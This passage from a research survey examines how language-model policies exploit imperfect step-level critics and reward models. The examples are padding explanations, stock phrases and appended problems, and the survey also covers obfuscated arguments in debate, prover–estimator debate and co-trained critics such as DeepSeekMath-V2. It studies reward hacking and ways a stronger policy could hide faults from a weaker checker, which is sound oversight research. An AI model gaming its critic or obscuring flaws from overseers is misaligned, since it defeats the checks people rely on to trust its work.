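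A better critic helped only partly when the rubric was incomplete. Judges rating overall quality without the rubric still found a loss after training against GPT-OSS-120B, but in both subjects it was less than half the loss from training against GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training critic, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained model's on 86% of medical questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and very little to things it should avoid. Process supervision has a similar weakness if the critic checks only that each step is valid, as the one-sentence answer showed.

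Raychev and colleagues likewise varied the judge while keeping the policy at 4 billion parameters. Larger answer-only judges led to better-rated stories up to 14 billion parameters, the largest size they tried. Among reasoning judges, the 8-billion one did slightly better than the 14-billion one. A reasoning judge that they stopped training early, at 79.2% accuracy on a fixed test set, produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge at 82.3%. The critic with the highest benchmark score may therefore not be the one that holds up best when a policy is trained against it.

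### Training with an exact record of the truth

These studies all rely on an imperfect measure of the truth, either another model or a final answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task where a program can compute the truth. The model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. A request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, and there are 124,416 possible combinations. For each combination, the program can list every minimal set of features that is enough to determine the decision, so it can score exactly how many of the model's cited reasons are relevant and how many necessary ones the model left out.

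The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against this exact critic and against several flawed ones, while the exact critic scored every output. They also measured each flawed critic's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They measured this before training for every critic in the table except the language model, which they tested after these runs.

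| Critic during training | Selection error | True score after training (0.731 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs |
| Language model (Claude Haiku) | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Checks only that the necessary features are there | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 in two runs |
| Checks only the decision itself | 0.504 | 0.714 |

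Two of the critics do not penalize irrelevant reasons. A model that cites nearly everything will always satisfy them, and the policy learned to do this. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three decided the case. The explanations got slightly shorter as the number of cited features grew, so a check on length would have missed the padding. On held-out cases, the critic that tests only whether the cited features are sufficient gave an average score of 0.940, while the true score was 0.667.

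The critic that checks only the decision had a far higher selection error but did less damage than the critics that the policy learned to exploit by padding its outputs. It gave every output the same top score almost from the start, so the policy learned nothing from it in 137 of the 150 steps. A critic's errors do harm only when they raise the scores of some outputs relative to others. A critic that is too harsh on every output can still be useful if it ranks them correctly.

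Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, two models and several training set-ups. The padding critic did damage in all ten repeats, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. But the damage was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

### A more competent start

One of these repeats comes close to testing the effect of ability on its own. With Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, training against the padding critic at first gave a true score only 0.017 lower than training against the exact critic. When the researchers started from a better version of the model, with a starting score of 0.764 instead of 0.672, and changed nothing else, the gap was 0.087. They conclude that a model needs a certain competence before it can exploit the critic at all.

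The evidence for this is thin. If the first measurement was about as uncertain as the second, the two estimates of the damage differ by only about 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance. With Qwen3-4B, the other model, a better start didn't increase the damage, which stayed at about 0.08. The damage is also measured against a policy trained on the exact reward, so it can grow because the better model learns more from good feedback, without exploiting the bad critic any more than before.

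Such a threshold is still plausible. Training can only reinforce an exploit that the policy sometimes produces, and a very weak policy may produce it too rarely. But padding an explanation takes little skill, so once a policy can do it, further ability shouldn't make much difference. That would fit the flat results for Qwen3-4B and for the larger policies in the rubric study. Further ability could matter more for exploits that take more skill.

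### Crude exploitation and subtle errors

Exploitation is crude when a reader or a simple program could spot it without following the argument, as with padding, stock phrases, an empty answer or an unusual number of steps. It is subtle when the work looks like an ordinary attempt at the problem but contains an invalid step that the critic accepts, as in GPT-4o's answer to the primes problem. A capability gap should matter most for subtle errors, because a critic needs to follow the reasoning to catch them.

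| Study | What training made more common | Crude or subtle | Measure of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Outputs that the small reward model overrates | Not separated | A larger reward model |
| Raychev and colleagues | Stock openings, among other things | Not separated | A larger judge |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Criteria only partly or loosely met; longer answers | Both | A panel of models |
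| Tiwari and colleagues | A favoured style; an empty sentence | Mostly crude | Final answers |
| *ScalePRM* | Appended problems; too many or too few steps | Crude | Final answers |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Stock phrases; some plausible but wrong solutions | Both | Final answers |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Irrelevant reasons | Crude | Exact computation |

The only study with exact ground truth is about padding, and in the studies that contain subtle errors, researchers have to infer them. Agrawal and colleagues print a wrong geometry solution whose orderly, locally plausible steps earned a high PRM score. This is a single example, and they also found that the exploiting policy overused certain stock words, so it's hard to say how much of the inflated reward came from reasoning errors.

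The researchers found that the exploit was specific to one critic. On problems that were very hard for the policy, training on the Qwen PRM's scores produced solutions that averaged 0.508 on that PRM but only 0.033 on the Math-Shepherd PRM. Under their own method, which uses the PRM only when every attempt at a problem has the wrong final answer, the averages were 0.201 and 0.142. They take the higher Math-Shepherd score as a sign of better reasoning. But fewer than 2% of the answers were right under either method, so Math-Shepherd may just miss different errors. A second critic can reveal a crude exploit of the first, but a higher score from it doesn't confirm that the reasoning is sound.

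Crude exploits are usually easier to fix, as the format rules in *ScalePRM* show, and fixing them may change what the policy learns next. While padding or an empty sentence earns the maximum score, training gives the policy no incentive to produce a convincing but invalid proof. Once those shortcuts are gone, the policy can exploit the critic only through the reasoning itself, where a stronger policy might well have an advantage. None of the studies follows one policy through this change.

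None of them combines a fixed step-level critic, policies both weaker and stronger than that critic, and true labels for the steps. So the two effects that matter most remain unmeasured: whether training raises blind-spot concentration faster when the policy reasons better than the critic, and whether the accepted-error rate rises as well. Final answers show only part of either effect.

An experiment on this would have to close off the crude exploits first, or they would hide any other effect. It would also have to label steps both before and after training, because a stronger policy's errors are often harder to catch even before training. The point at which the policies are compared matters too. After equal numbers of training steps, a faster learner will have moved further from its starting point, but at equal distances it will have had less training. Labeling would take the most work,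 judging by the 500 hours of expert marking behind *Hard2Verify*. A task where correct labels can be computed, like the access rules, would remove most of that work, but its steps may be too simple for a strong policy to make mistakes that a weaker critic can't follow.

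## What if nobody can find the faulty step?

In the cases so far, an expert marker, a program or a critic with better instructions could find the faulty step. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described arguments where both sides know the conclusion is false but neither can say which step is wrong. They called these obfuscated arguments.

### How the problem came up

Barnes and Christiano were testing debate, a form of supervision that *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had proposed. Two models argue about a question too complicated for a human to judge directly, and the human decides which gave the most true and useful information. In Barnes and Christiano's tests, people played all the roles. The debaters argued over physics problems. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easier physics problem wrong. Debaters split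 their claims into subclaims and argued about one disputed subclaim at a time until they reached something the judge could assess.

Dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. At each early fork, nobody could tell which half of the argument contained the mistake. This undermined the hope that an honest debater could always steer towards the flaw, and that the judge would therefore need to see only a small part of a very large argument. Honest arguments were also hard to trust. Two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

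Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors and argues in two steps that there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one step is false but can't say which, because identifying a false step every time the argument splits would amount to factoring the number.

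A dishonest debater can also claim that a long, sound proof has a faulty step that nobody can find. To the judge, that proof looks like a flawed one, because almost every step in the flawed proof is right too. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, 50 random checks will miss it 95% of the time.

The researchers don't expect the RSA argument to fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, so the failure to find a false step is weak evidence that the argument is sound. The researchers consider the physics arguments harder. An expert's confidence may rest on experience and a feel for which approach works, and turning that into steps a layperson can check may take a very long argument.

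### How this differs from a blind spot

When a critic misses a fault because of an ordinary blind spot, a better critic would find it. But even the policy that wrote an obfuscated argument may not be able to find the fault in it. Three cases show the difference.

| Case | Example | Who can find the fault | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subtle slip | GPT-4o forgets that 2 + 2 is even in the primes problem | A better critic, or the same one with better instructions | A better check |
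| A fault only the policy can see | The policy multiplies two large primes, keeps them secret, and claims that the product has no factor below X | The policy, or a copy of it that can read its notes | Giving the critic what the policy knows |
| A fault nobody can see | The same claim about RSA-2048 | Nobody involved | A different kind of argument |

Only the RSA-2048 case is an obfuscated argument. Whether an argument counts as obfuscated depends on who is involved. If someone discovered a new factoring method, the same argument would become an ordinary blind spot for any critic that didn't know the method.

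A critic can also reject an obfuscated argument without finding the faulty step. In the RSA case, it can run the primality test, which shows that the conclusion is false. This stops the error from getting through, but the critic still can't identify which step the policy should change, so process supervision gives no more guidance here than outcome supervision. For many questions, there is also no quick test of the conclusion.

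### A thousand steps at 0.999

Even when a critic is perfectly calibrated, every step of a long solution can score highly while the solution as a whole is probably wrong. Suppose a solution has 1,000 steps and the critic gives each one a score of 0.999, so that one in every thousand steps with this score is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole solution is right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

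The independence matters a great deal, as the table shows. In every row, each step has a 99.9% chance of being right.

| How the errors fall | Minimum score | Mean score | Product of scores | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.37 | 37% |
| Exactly one wrong step, in an unknown place | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.37 | 0% |
| All steps right or all wrong together | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.37 | 99.9% |

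The minimum and the mean ignore the length of the solution. With a cut-off of 0.5, both accept all such solutions, and if errors are independent, 63% of the accepted solutions are wrong. The product takes length into account, but it gives the right answer only in the first row. In the last row, every step might rely on the same definition, so the solution is right if the definition is right and wrong if it isn't. The product would then reject a solution that is almost certainly right. No other rule for combining the scores can fix this, because the scores are the same in all three rows.

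The middle row describes an obfuscated argument, and Barnes and Christiano explain how to build one. Someone defending a false claim F picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as not, then asserts that A is true and that A implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, but identifying it requires finding out whether A is true. Each assertion can then be split in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false, and each has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

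The product is also very sensitive to small errors in calibration. If the true chance of a correct step is 0.9999 instead of 0.999, the whole solution is right 90% of the time instead of 37%. Telling these two chances apart would take a very large test. Among the 1,860 expert-marked steps in *Hard2Verify*, we would expect about two errors if the chance were 0.999 and most likely none if it were 0.9999.

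### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to forbid unexplained claims. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) requires debaters to write out the complete argument in steps that a human could judge, so an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. A debater who claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X would have to prove it, and could not hide the lack of a proof by splitting the claim into smaller ones.

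This takes little of the human's time, since the human may have to judge only a single step. Judges in debate generally need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge can decide a debate about a computation of s basic operations by reading at most log(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations. The debaters' work is the larger burden, because in doubly-efficient debate it grows with the length of the full argument, which may be far too long to write.

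Process supervision resembles doubly-efficient debate in that the policy writes out its steps. But debate's guarantee depends on an opponent that detects bad steps, and a critic with a blind spot sometimes misses them.

### Prover–estimator debate

Another solution is to stop asking the critic to find the fault. In prover–estimator debate, the critic only has to express the right amount of doubt about each part of the argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published the protocol in 2025, but its main theorem contained an error. Three new co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, works as follows:

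1. The prover, which has the policy's role, answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator, which has the critic's role, gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The more this probability favours the prover's answer, the better the prover's chance of a small initial reward.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
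3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains and the estimator loses by the size of the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses and the estimator gains.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim with higher stakes.
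6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and this verdict takes the place of the estimator's new probability.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator can report that one of the ten is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. This report is consistent with the original claim being false. Ten separate scores of 0.9 could not express it, because they don't show how the errors are related.

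The prover must now pick a subclaim, and nine times out of ten it picks a true one. The estimator gives that subclaim 90%, which is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the estimator will be off by at most one point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the estimator's error, so it gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw it can't find.

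For less tidy arguments, the proof relies on indistinguishability, which means that the prover cannot, on average over many questions, tell the estimator's probabilities apart from the truth. The probabilities don't have to be right for each subclaim. Similarly, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, it will either rain or not, but nobody without better information can expect to profit by betting against the forecast.

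To prove that such an estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with one that treats all combinations as equally likely. They look for any test that the prover could use to tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth, and adjust the probabilities to defeat that test. They show that the useful tests run out after a limited number of adjustments. As they point out, nobody can carry out this procedure because every adjustment requires the true answers, so the proof doesn't show how to train a good estimator.

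### The guarantee and its stability condition

The theorem has two parts. Let d be the depth of the debate and ρ (rho) a measure of how fragile the argument is.

- An honest prover that can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A larger estimator makes η smaller.

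With ρ = 2 and d = 3, a prover that is always right earns at least 0.0625, while one that is right 60% of the time earns at most 0.0375 plus η. Training therefore favours correct answers if it finds the best strategies for both sides and η is small enough. The second part of the theorem holds even for unstable arguments, so a dishonest prover can't get around it by making its argument unstable.

An argument is ρ-stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε, no matter how the errors are correlated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

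In a chain of reasoning where every step must hold, ρ equals the number of steps. If a 1,000-step chain has one error in a random place, each step has only a 0.001 probability of being wrong, but the chain always fails. Repeatedly halving the chain doesn't help. Each split has ρ = 2, but reaching single steps takes ten rounds, and the values multiply to 1,024.

Most mathematical proofs are chains of this kind, so the guarantee for honest provers is of little use for them. An estimator can defeat a sound proof by spreading a little doubt over all its steps, so the protocol can reject good work as well as errors. Several independent proofs of a theorem wouldn't solve this, because the argument has to be stable at every level and each proof is still a chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover–estimator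 debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

Barnes made this objection in the comments on an earlier announcement, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She praised the technical work but said the protocol didn't solve the examples from 2020. The original problem was to tell honest fragile arguments from dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. She would like a protocol that can identify when the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. In the RSA debate, for example, mathematicians can quickly judge the lemmas behind a primality test, but they have no similar intuition about where the factors lie.

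Any way around this limit may require many verdicts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026; not the Li of *Wrong the Same Way*) proves that if a protocol can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts, the number it needs grows in proportion to ρ^d. For a chain of 1,000 separate steps, a checker that is right 90% of the time needs at least 800 verdicts. A PRM can produce 1,000 scores in one pass, but only correct verdicts count toward the theorem's minimum.

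### What a weaker estimator can do

The size of the estimator the theorem requires can grow in proportion to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims per round and n is the length of the question in bits. With five subclaims, d = 3 and η = 0.01, that is about 15 billion operations for each bit of the question, ignoring constant factors. This is a proven upper limit, and a real estimator might need far fewer. But any of those operations may be a call to the prover, so the theorem assumes that the estimator can use the prover's abilities.

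A critic that is weaker than the policy and can't consult it has no such guarantee. In the example with ten subclaims, suppose the prover knows which one is false. It can pick that subclaim, say that the estimator's 90% is too high, and collect a large reward despite giving a false answer to the original question. Prover–estimator debate therefore handles faults that nobody can see better than faults that only the policy can see. Irving confirmed this limitation in the comments on the 2025 announcement, writing that if the prover is a stronger model, one should expect arguments that it can navigate and the estimator can't defend against.

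The protocol by Li and colleagues looks more promising for a weak critic. The prover states whether each subclaim is true. The critic then calculates ρ, a measure of how fragile the argument is, and the prover loses immediately if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more, and the debate continues until a human judges the last one. If the prover's original answer is false, it loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The critic only has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion and never has to recognise a false one.

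In the drug example, a prover that falsely claims two-thirds support must be wrong about at least a quarter of the studies it counts as supportive, so a random pick from those studies has at least a one-in-four chance of being one it got wrong. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, each debate has at least a 1/64 chance of exposing a false answer, and about 290 debates would have a 99% chance of exposing it. This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. But it covers the same class of arguments as prover–estimator debate, and it still depends on people judging the final claims correctly.

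These results are theoretical, and a first attempt to train prover–estimator debate went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used small open models, starting with Llama-3.2-1B, on questions about long reading passages. They trained the estimator to match the verdicts of larger models and the prover to increase its reward. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the strategies the game rewards and those that gradient-based training can learn, and they say that scale alone does not explain it.

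The experiment suggests that the game is hard to train, but it provides little evidence about whether a well-trained estimator would stop obfuscated arguments. The models were small, and even before any training, the estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability. The task also left little room for obfuscation, since the researchers chose questions that anyone with basic reading skills could answer.

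### Would training against a step critic produce such arguments?

None of the training experiments in the previous section tested for obfuscated arguments. The solutions in *Hard2Verify* mostly seem to contain ordinary errors, because experts were able to mark the faulty steps, but any faults the experts missed would be unmarked. Irving argued in 2025 that the scalable-oversight experiments since Barnes and Christiano's had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Whether training would produce them is therefore unknown.

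The policy has at least an incentive to split its reasoning into smaller steps. Suppose a step has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the policy spreads the same reasoning over 100 small steps with independent errors. A calibrated critic would score each small step at about 0.999, so the minimum step score rises from 0.90 to 0.999, although the reasoning is no more likely to be right. The policy in *ScalePRM* learned to split its steps under a somewhat different reward. A policy could take this much further without intending to deceive, simply by asserting convenient lemmas without knowing whether they are true, which is roughly what Barnes and Christiano describe.

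Other considerations make such arguments less likely. Padding and empty answers are easier to learn, so a policy would probably find those first. If the reward also checks the final answer against a known one, an argument for a false conclusion would earn nothing. If the reward multiplies the step scores, a policy gains nothing by splitting a step as long as the critic's scores are calibrated and the errors are independent, because the product stays the same.

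A wider capability gap between the policy and its critic could make faults that nobody can find more common or less common. Obfuscated arguments don't require a gap, since they came up between human debaters. A better policy may be able to find faults in its own work that nobody could find before. The weaker critic would still miss those faults, but a copy of the policy might catch them.

But a stronger policy may also rely on concepts that the critic doesn't have. An inference that takes the policy one line might take hundreds of steps to explain to the critic, just as an expert might need a long explanation to justify a quick judgment to a layperson. Those steps might not match how the policy reached its answer, so the policy might not be able to check them reliably either. Correct conclusions would then come with long, fragile arguments that look like obfuscated ones. The critic would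 probably let more errors through if it accepted any solution whose steps all looked right, but if it rejected fragile arguments, it would also reject much of the work in which the policy surpasses it.

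## Can a critic trained alongside the policy keep pace?

Developers can also co-train the critic with the policy, by updating the critic on the policy's latest outputs, training the policy against the new critic, and repeating. The theory by Balcan and colleagues favours such a critic over a fixed one, but it assumes an expert who corrects every wrong verdict. In practice, a faulty step that the critic accepts looks like any other accepted step in the training records, so the critic can learn from it only if some source other than its own current verdict reveals the fault.

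### Where labels for new errors come from

| Source of the label | Errors it can reveal | Errors it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Solutions with a wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| People | Faults that a marker has the time and skill to find | Faults that the markers can't follow |
| Agreement among samples | Answers that differ from the majority | Errors that most samples share |
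| More checks by the critic | Faults that the critic finds only some of the time | Faults that it never finds |

Known answers are equally reliable for strong and weak policies, but unsolved problems don't have them. Human marking takes longer as errors become subtler. A stronger policy's majority answer is more likely to be right, but training on majority answers makes the samples more alike, so the remaining errors tend to be shared. Extra checks are attractive for hard problems because they need only computation.

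Developers can also create errors by altering correct solutions. The labels are then certain, but the critic learns from errors that the policy may never make.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trained its critic

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used two of these sources, first people and then the critic's own repeated checks. They collected 17,503 contest proof problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error.

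The critic reads a proof, writes an analysis that lists any faults, and predicts the score. If its output has the required format, its reward is

1 − |predicted score − expert score|

This reward depends only on the score. When a proof deserves 0, the critic can get the full reward by predicting 0 and inventing a fault. To prevent this, the researchers added meta-verification, a check on whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Experts graded a set of the critic's analyses, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to imitate those grades. They then multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so inventing a fault lowers the critic's reward even when the score is right.

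The average grade of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. Some of this gain could be over-optimization, because the meta-verifier assigned the grades and the critic was trained to raise them. Meta-verification also targets false alarms by checking the faults that an analysis reports, so it offers little protection against faults the analysis doesn't mention.

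In experiments by Kong and colleagues, rewarding a critic's explanations improved its verdicts. A critic rewarded only for its verdicts caught 67% of invalid proofs, while one also rewarded for its explanations caught 72%. Both accepted about 66% of valid proofs. But the meta-verifier in these experiments compared each explanation with an expert's account of the error, so it could detect when the critic had missed the real fault. DeepSeek's meta-verifier had no such account when it labelled new proofs.

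### What the policy earns for admitting a fault

The policy in DeepSeekMath-V2 writes a proof, then analyzes and scores it. The critic's score for the proof makes up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depends on whether the policy's score matches the critic's, and is multiplied by a meta-verification grade for the analysis. The table applies this formula to a few cases, assuming a grade of 1 whenever the two scores match.

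| Proof | Critic's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, and the critic finds the fault | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Wrong, and the critic finds the fault | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, and the critic misses the fault | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, and the critic misses the fault | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

The policy gains reward by admitting a fault that the critic also finds, as the researchers intended, but it loses 0.24 if it correctly reports a fault that the critic missed. A policy that is better than its critic at finding errors therefore has an incentive not to report the errors that the critic most needs to learn from. It can avoid the penalty by repairing the proof, so this incentive matters mainly for faults that it can find but not fix.

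### Labels without people

As the policy improved, the researchers needed labels for its new proofs. At first they ran the critic several times on each proof to help human markers spot possible faults. They then noticed that judging a reported fault is easier than finding one, and automated the whole procedure:

1. The critic writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model makes m meta-verification checks, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
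3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives meta-verification, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but they do not give an agreement rate in their account of the procedure.

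The procedure can teach the critic to find an error more reliably if it already finds that error occasionally. Suppose n is 64 and k is 3, the analyses are independent, and meta-verification confirms every real fault and rejects every false alarm. (These numbers are illustrative.) A flawed proof then has the following chances:

| Chance that one analysis finds the fault | Labelled as flawed | Set aside | Labelled as correct |
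|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 5% | 63% | 34% | 4% |
| 1% | 3% | 45% | 53% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the top two rows, the critic gets a training example that corrects most of its mistakes. In the bottom row, the flawed proof enters the training set labelled as correct, so the next critic learns to accept it with more confidence. Automatic labelling can therefore shrink one part of the critic's blind spot while reinforcing another.

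### The results and who checked them

For its hardest tests, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs of each problem and analysed each proof 64 times. It then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Unnamed experts marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 4 of 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

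The evidence on other tests is weaker. On a benchmark of 60 olympiad-style problems, DeepSeek's experts graded its model's proofs, while the scores for rival models came from the benchmark's creators. On 91 in-house problems, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but DeepSeek's own critic did the grading. The policy had trained against earlier versions of that critic, so it might score well even if its proofs were no better than its rivals'.

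The contest results give some evidence about the accepted-error rate. All 20 problems that the model fully solved had proofs that passed all 64 checks, and on the others it typically identified the real faults in its own work. This is encouraging for a critic whose last two rounds of training used no human labels. But even if none of 20 accepted proofs were wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. The experiments also don't include a run with a frozen critic, so they can't show how much updating the critic contributed.

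### How far repeated checks can go

If one pass has a 5% chance of catching an error, the error has a 0.95^64, or about 3.8%, chance of surviving 64 independent passes. If one pass has no chance of catching it, the error survives any number of passes. To see how repeated passes change which errors remain, suppose there are 1,000 wrong proofs. One pass has a 50% chance of catching each of 800 of them, a 5% chance of catching each of another 150, and no chance of catching the other 50.

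| Passes | Wrong proofs still accepted | Share of them that no further pass can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 593 | 8% |
| 8 | 153 | 33% |
| 64 | 56 | 90% |

Far fewer errors get through after 64 passes, but nearly all of those that do are ones this critic can never detect. Selecting solutions with a fixed critic has the same effect.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) derives the resulting limit. Let b be the share of errors that the critic always accepts. If the critic never rejects correct work, the accepted-error rate after any number of passes is at least what the accepted-error formula gives for a miss rate of b. With b = 5%, that minimum is 4.8% for a policy that is wrong half the time and 0.6% for one that is wrong a tenth of the time. Equivalently, repeated passes can improve the odds that accepted work is correct by at most a factor of 1/b, which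 is 20 here. Han calls this the blind-spot ceiling.

Repeated checks can remove fewer errors than expected, even when every error has some chance of being caught. The errors that survive the early passes tend to be those the critic misses most often, so each later pass removes a smaller share of what is left. In one of Han's examples, half the answers are wrong, one pass catches 70% of errors on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Treating the passes as independent gives an estimate that 0.0006% of answers will be wrong after ten passes. The correct figure is 1.8%, about 3,000 times as high.

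Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, but the results of Kong and colleagues fit it well. Their trained critic missed 23% of invalid proofs in one pass. If its errors had been independent from pass to pass and equally likely on every proof, fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000 would have survived eight passes. In fact, 15% survived, so most errors that got past the critic once got past it every time. The gap between the two rates is far too large to be chance, even in a test of only 94 proofs.

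Extra passes also give a critic more chances to reject correct work. Han shows that extra passes can eventually do more harm than good if correct solutions that almost always pass are rarer than errors that almost always pass. This did not happen in Kong and colleagues' experiment, where acceptance of valid proofs fell only from 81% to 79% over eight passes. The critic's false alarms were as consistent as its misses, so repeated passes rejected few additional valid proofs.

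Han concludes that a developer should vary the critic instead of running it more often, for example by using another model family or a tool that checks calculations. Naik and colleagues similarly found that a varied set of prompts does better than many runs of the best one. Repeated runs also make it hard to tell how many errors the critic can never catch. An error that each pass has a 1% chance of catching survives 64 passes more than half the time, so it usually looks the same as one the critic can never catch.

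Co-training could raise this ceiling because the critic changes between rounds. A critic that learns from the errors it rarely catches may start to notice related errors it used to always miss. To test this, experts would have to mark a large sample of the proofs that passed all 64 checks in each round.

### A policy and critic from the same model

Each training round in DeepSeekMath-V2 begins with the critic, and the policy then starts as a copy of it. From the second round onwards, the new critic starts from a model that combines the skills of the policy and the critic. The critic therefore inherits what the policy has learned, which keeps the capability gap close to zero. This may be the most practical way for a critic to keep pace, but it leaves open whether a weaker critic can check a stronger policy.

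A policy and critic with a shared origin may also make the same errors. If the policy learned a false lemma in training, a critic with the same parameters will probably accept it too. Han advises making the critic less like the policy, which is the opposite of DeepSeek's approach.

Some evidence suggests that a copy of the policy acting as critic can catch some errors that the policy misses in its own work. Shao and colleagues found that when they prompted the policy to write and assess a proof together, it tended to label the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. Han cites a study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when these were presented as someone else's work.

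The kinds of error a model overlooks as a critic are also not necessarily the kinds it makes as a policy. Kong and colleagues found structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, in only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs. But when GPT-5.5 acted as critic and accepted invalid proofs, it had overlooked a structural error in 25 of 112 cases.

### Frozen and updated critics compared

To isolate the effect of updating the critic, researchers have to train the same policy against a frozen critic for comparison. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with two small policies and a critic of 1.5 billion parameters. The critic receives the known answer and gives one score to the whole solution. For each update, a rule-based program picks a correct solution the policy has just written, and another model alters it to make the answer wrong. The critic then trains to score the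 original above the altered version.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based answer check | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen critic | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Updated critic | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper prints 38.9% for the Qwen policy under the frozen critic, but its five scores average 29.2%.)

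With the frozen critic, the Qwen policy's reward jumped to nearly 1 after about 120 steps as its accuracy collapsed, whereas with the updated critic the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. Updating the critic therefore prevented a severe case of exploitation. But it improved on the simple answer check by only half a point, and the updates relied on that check, so a developer who has known answers gains little from this critic.

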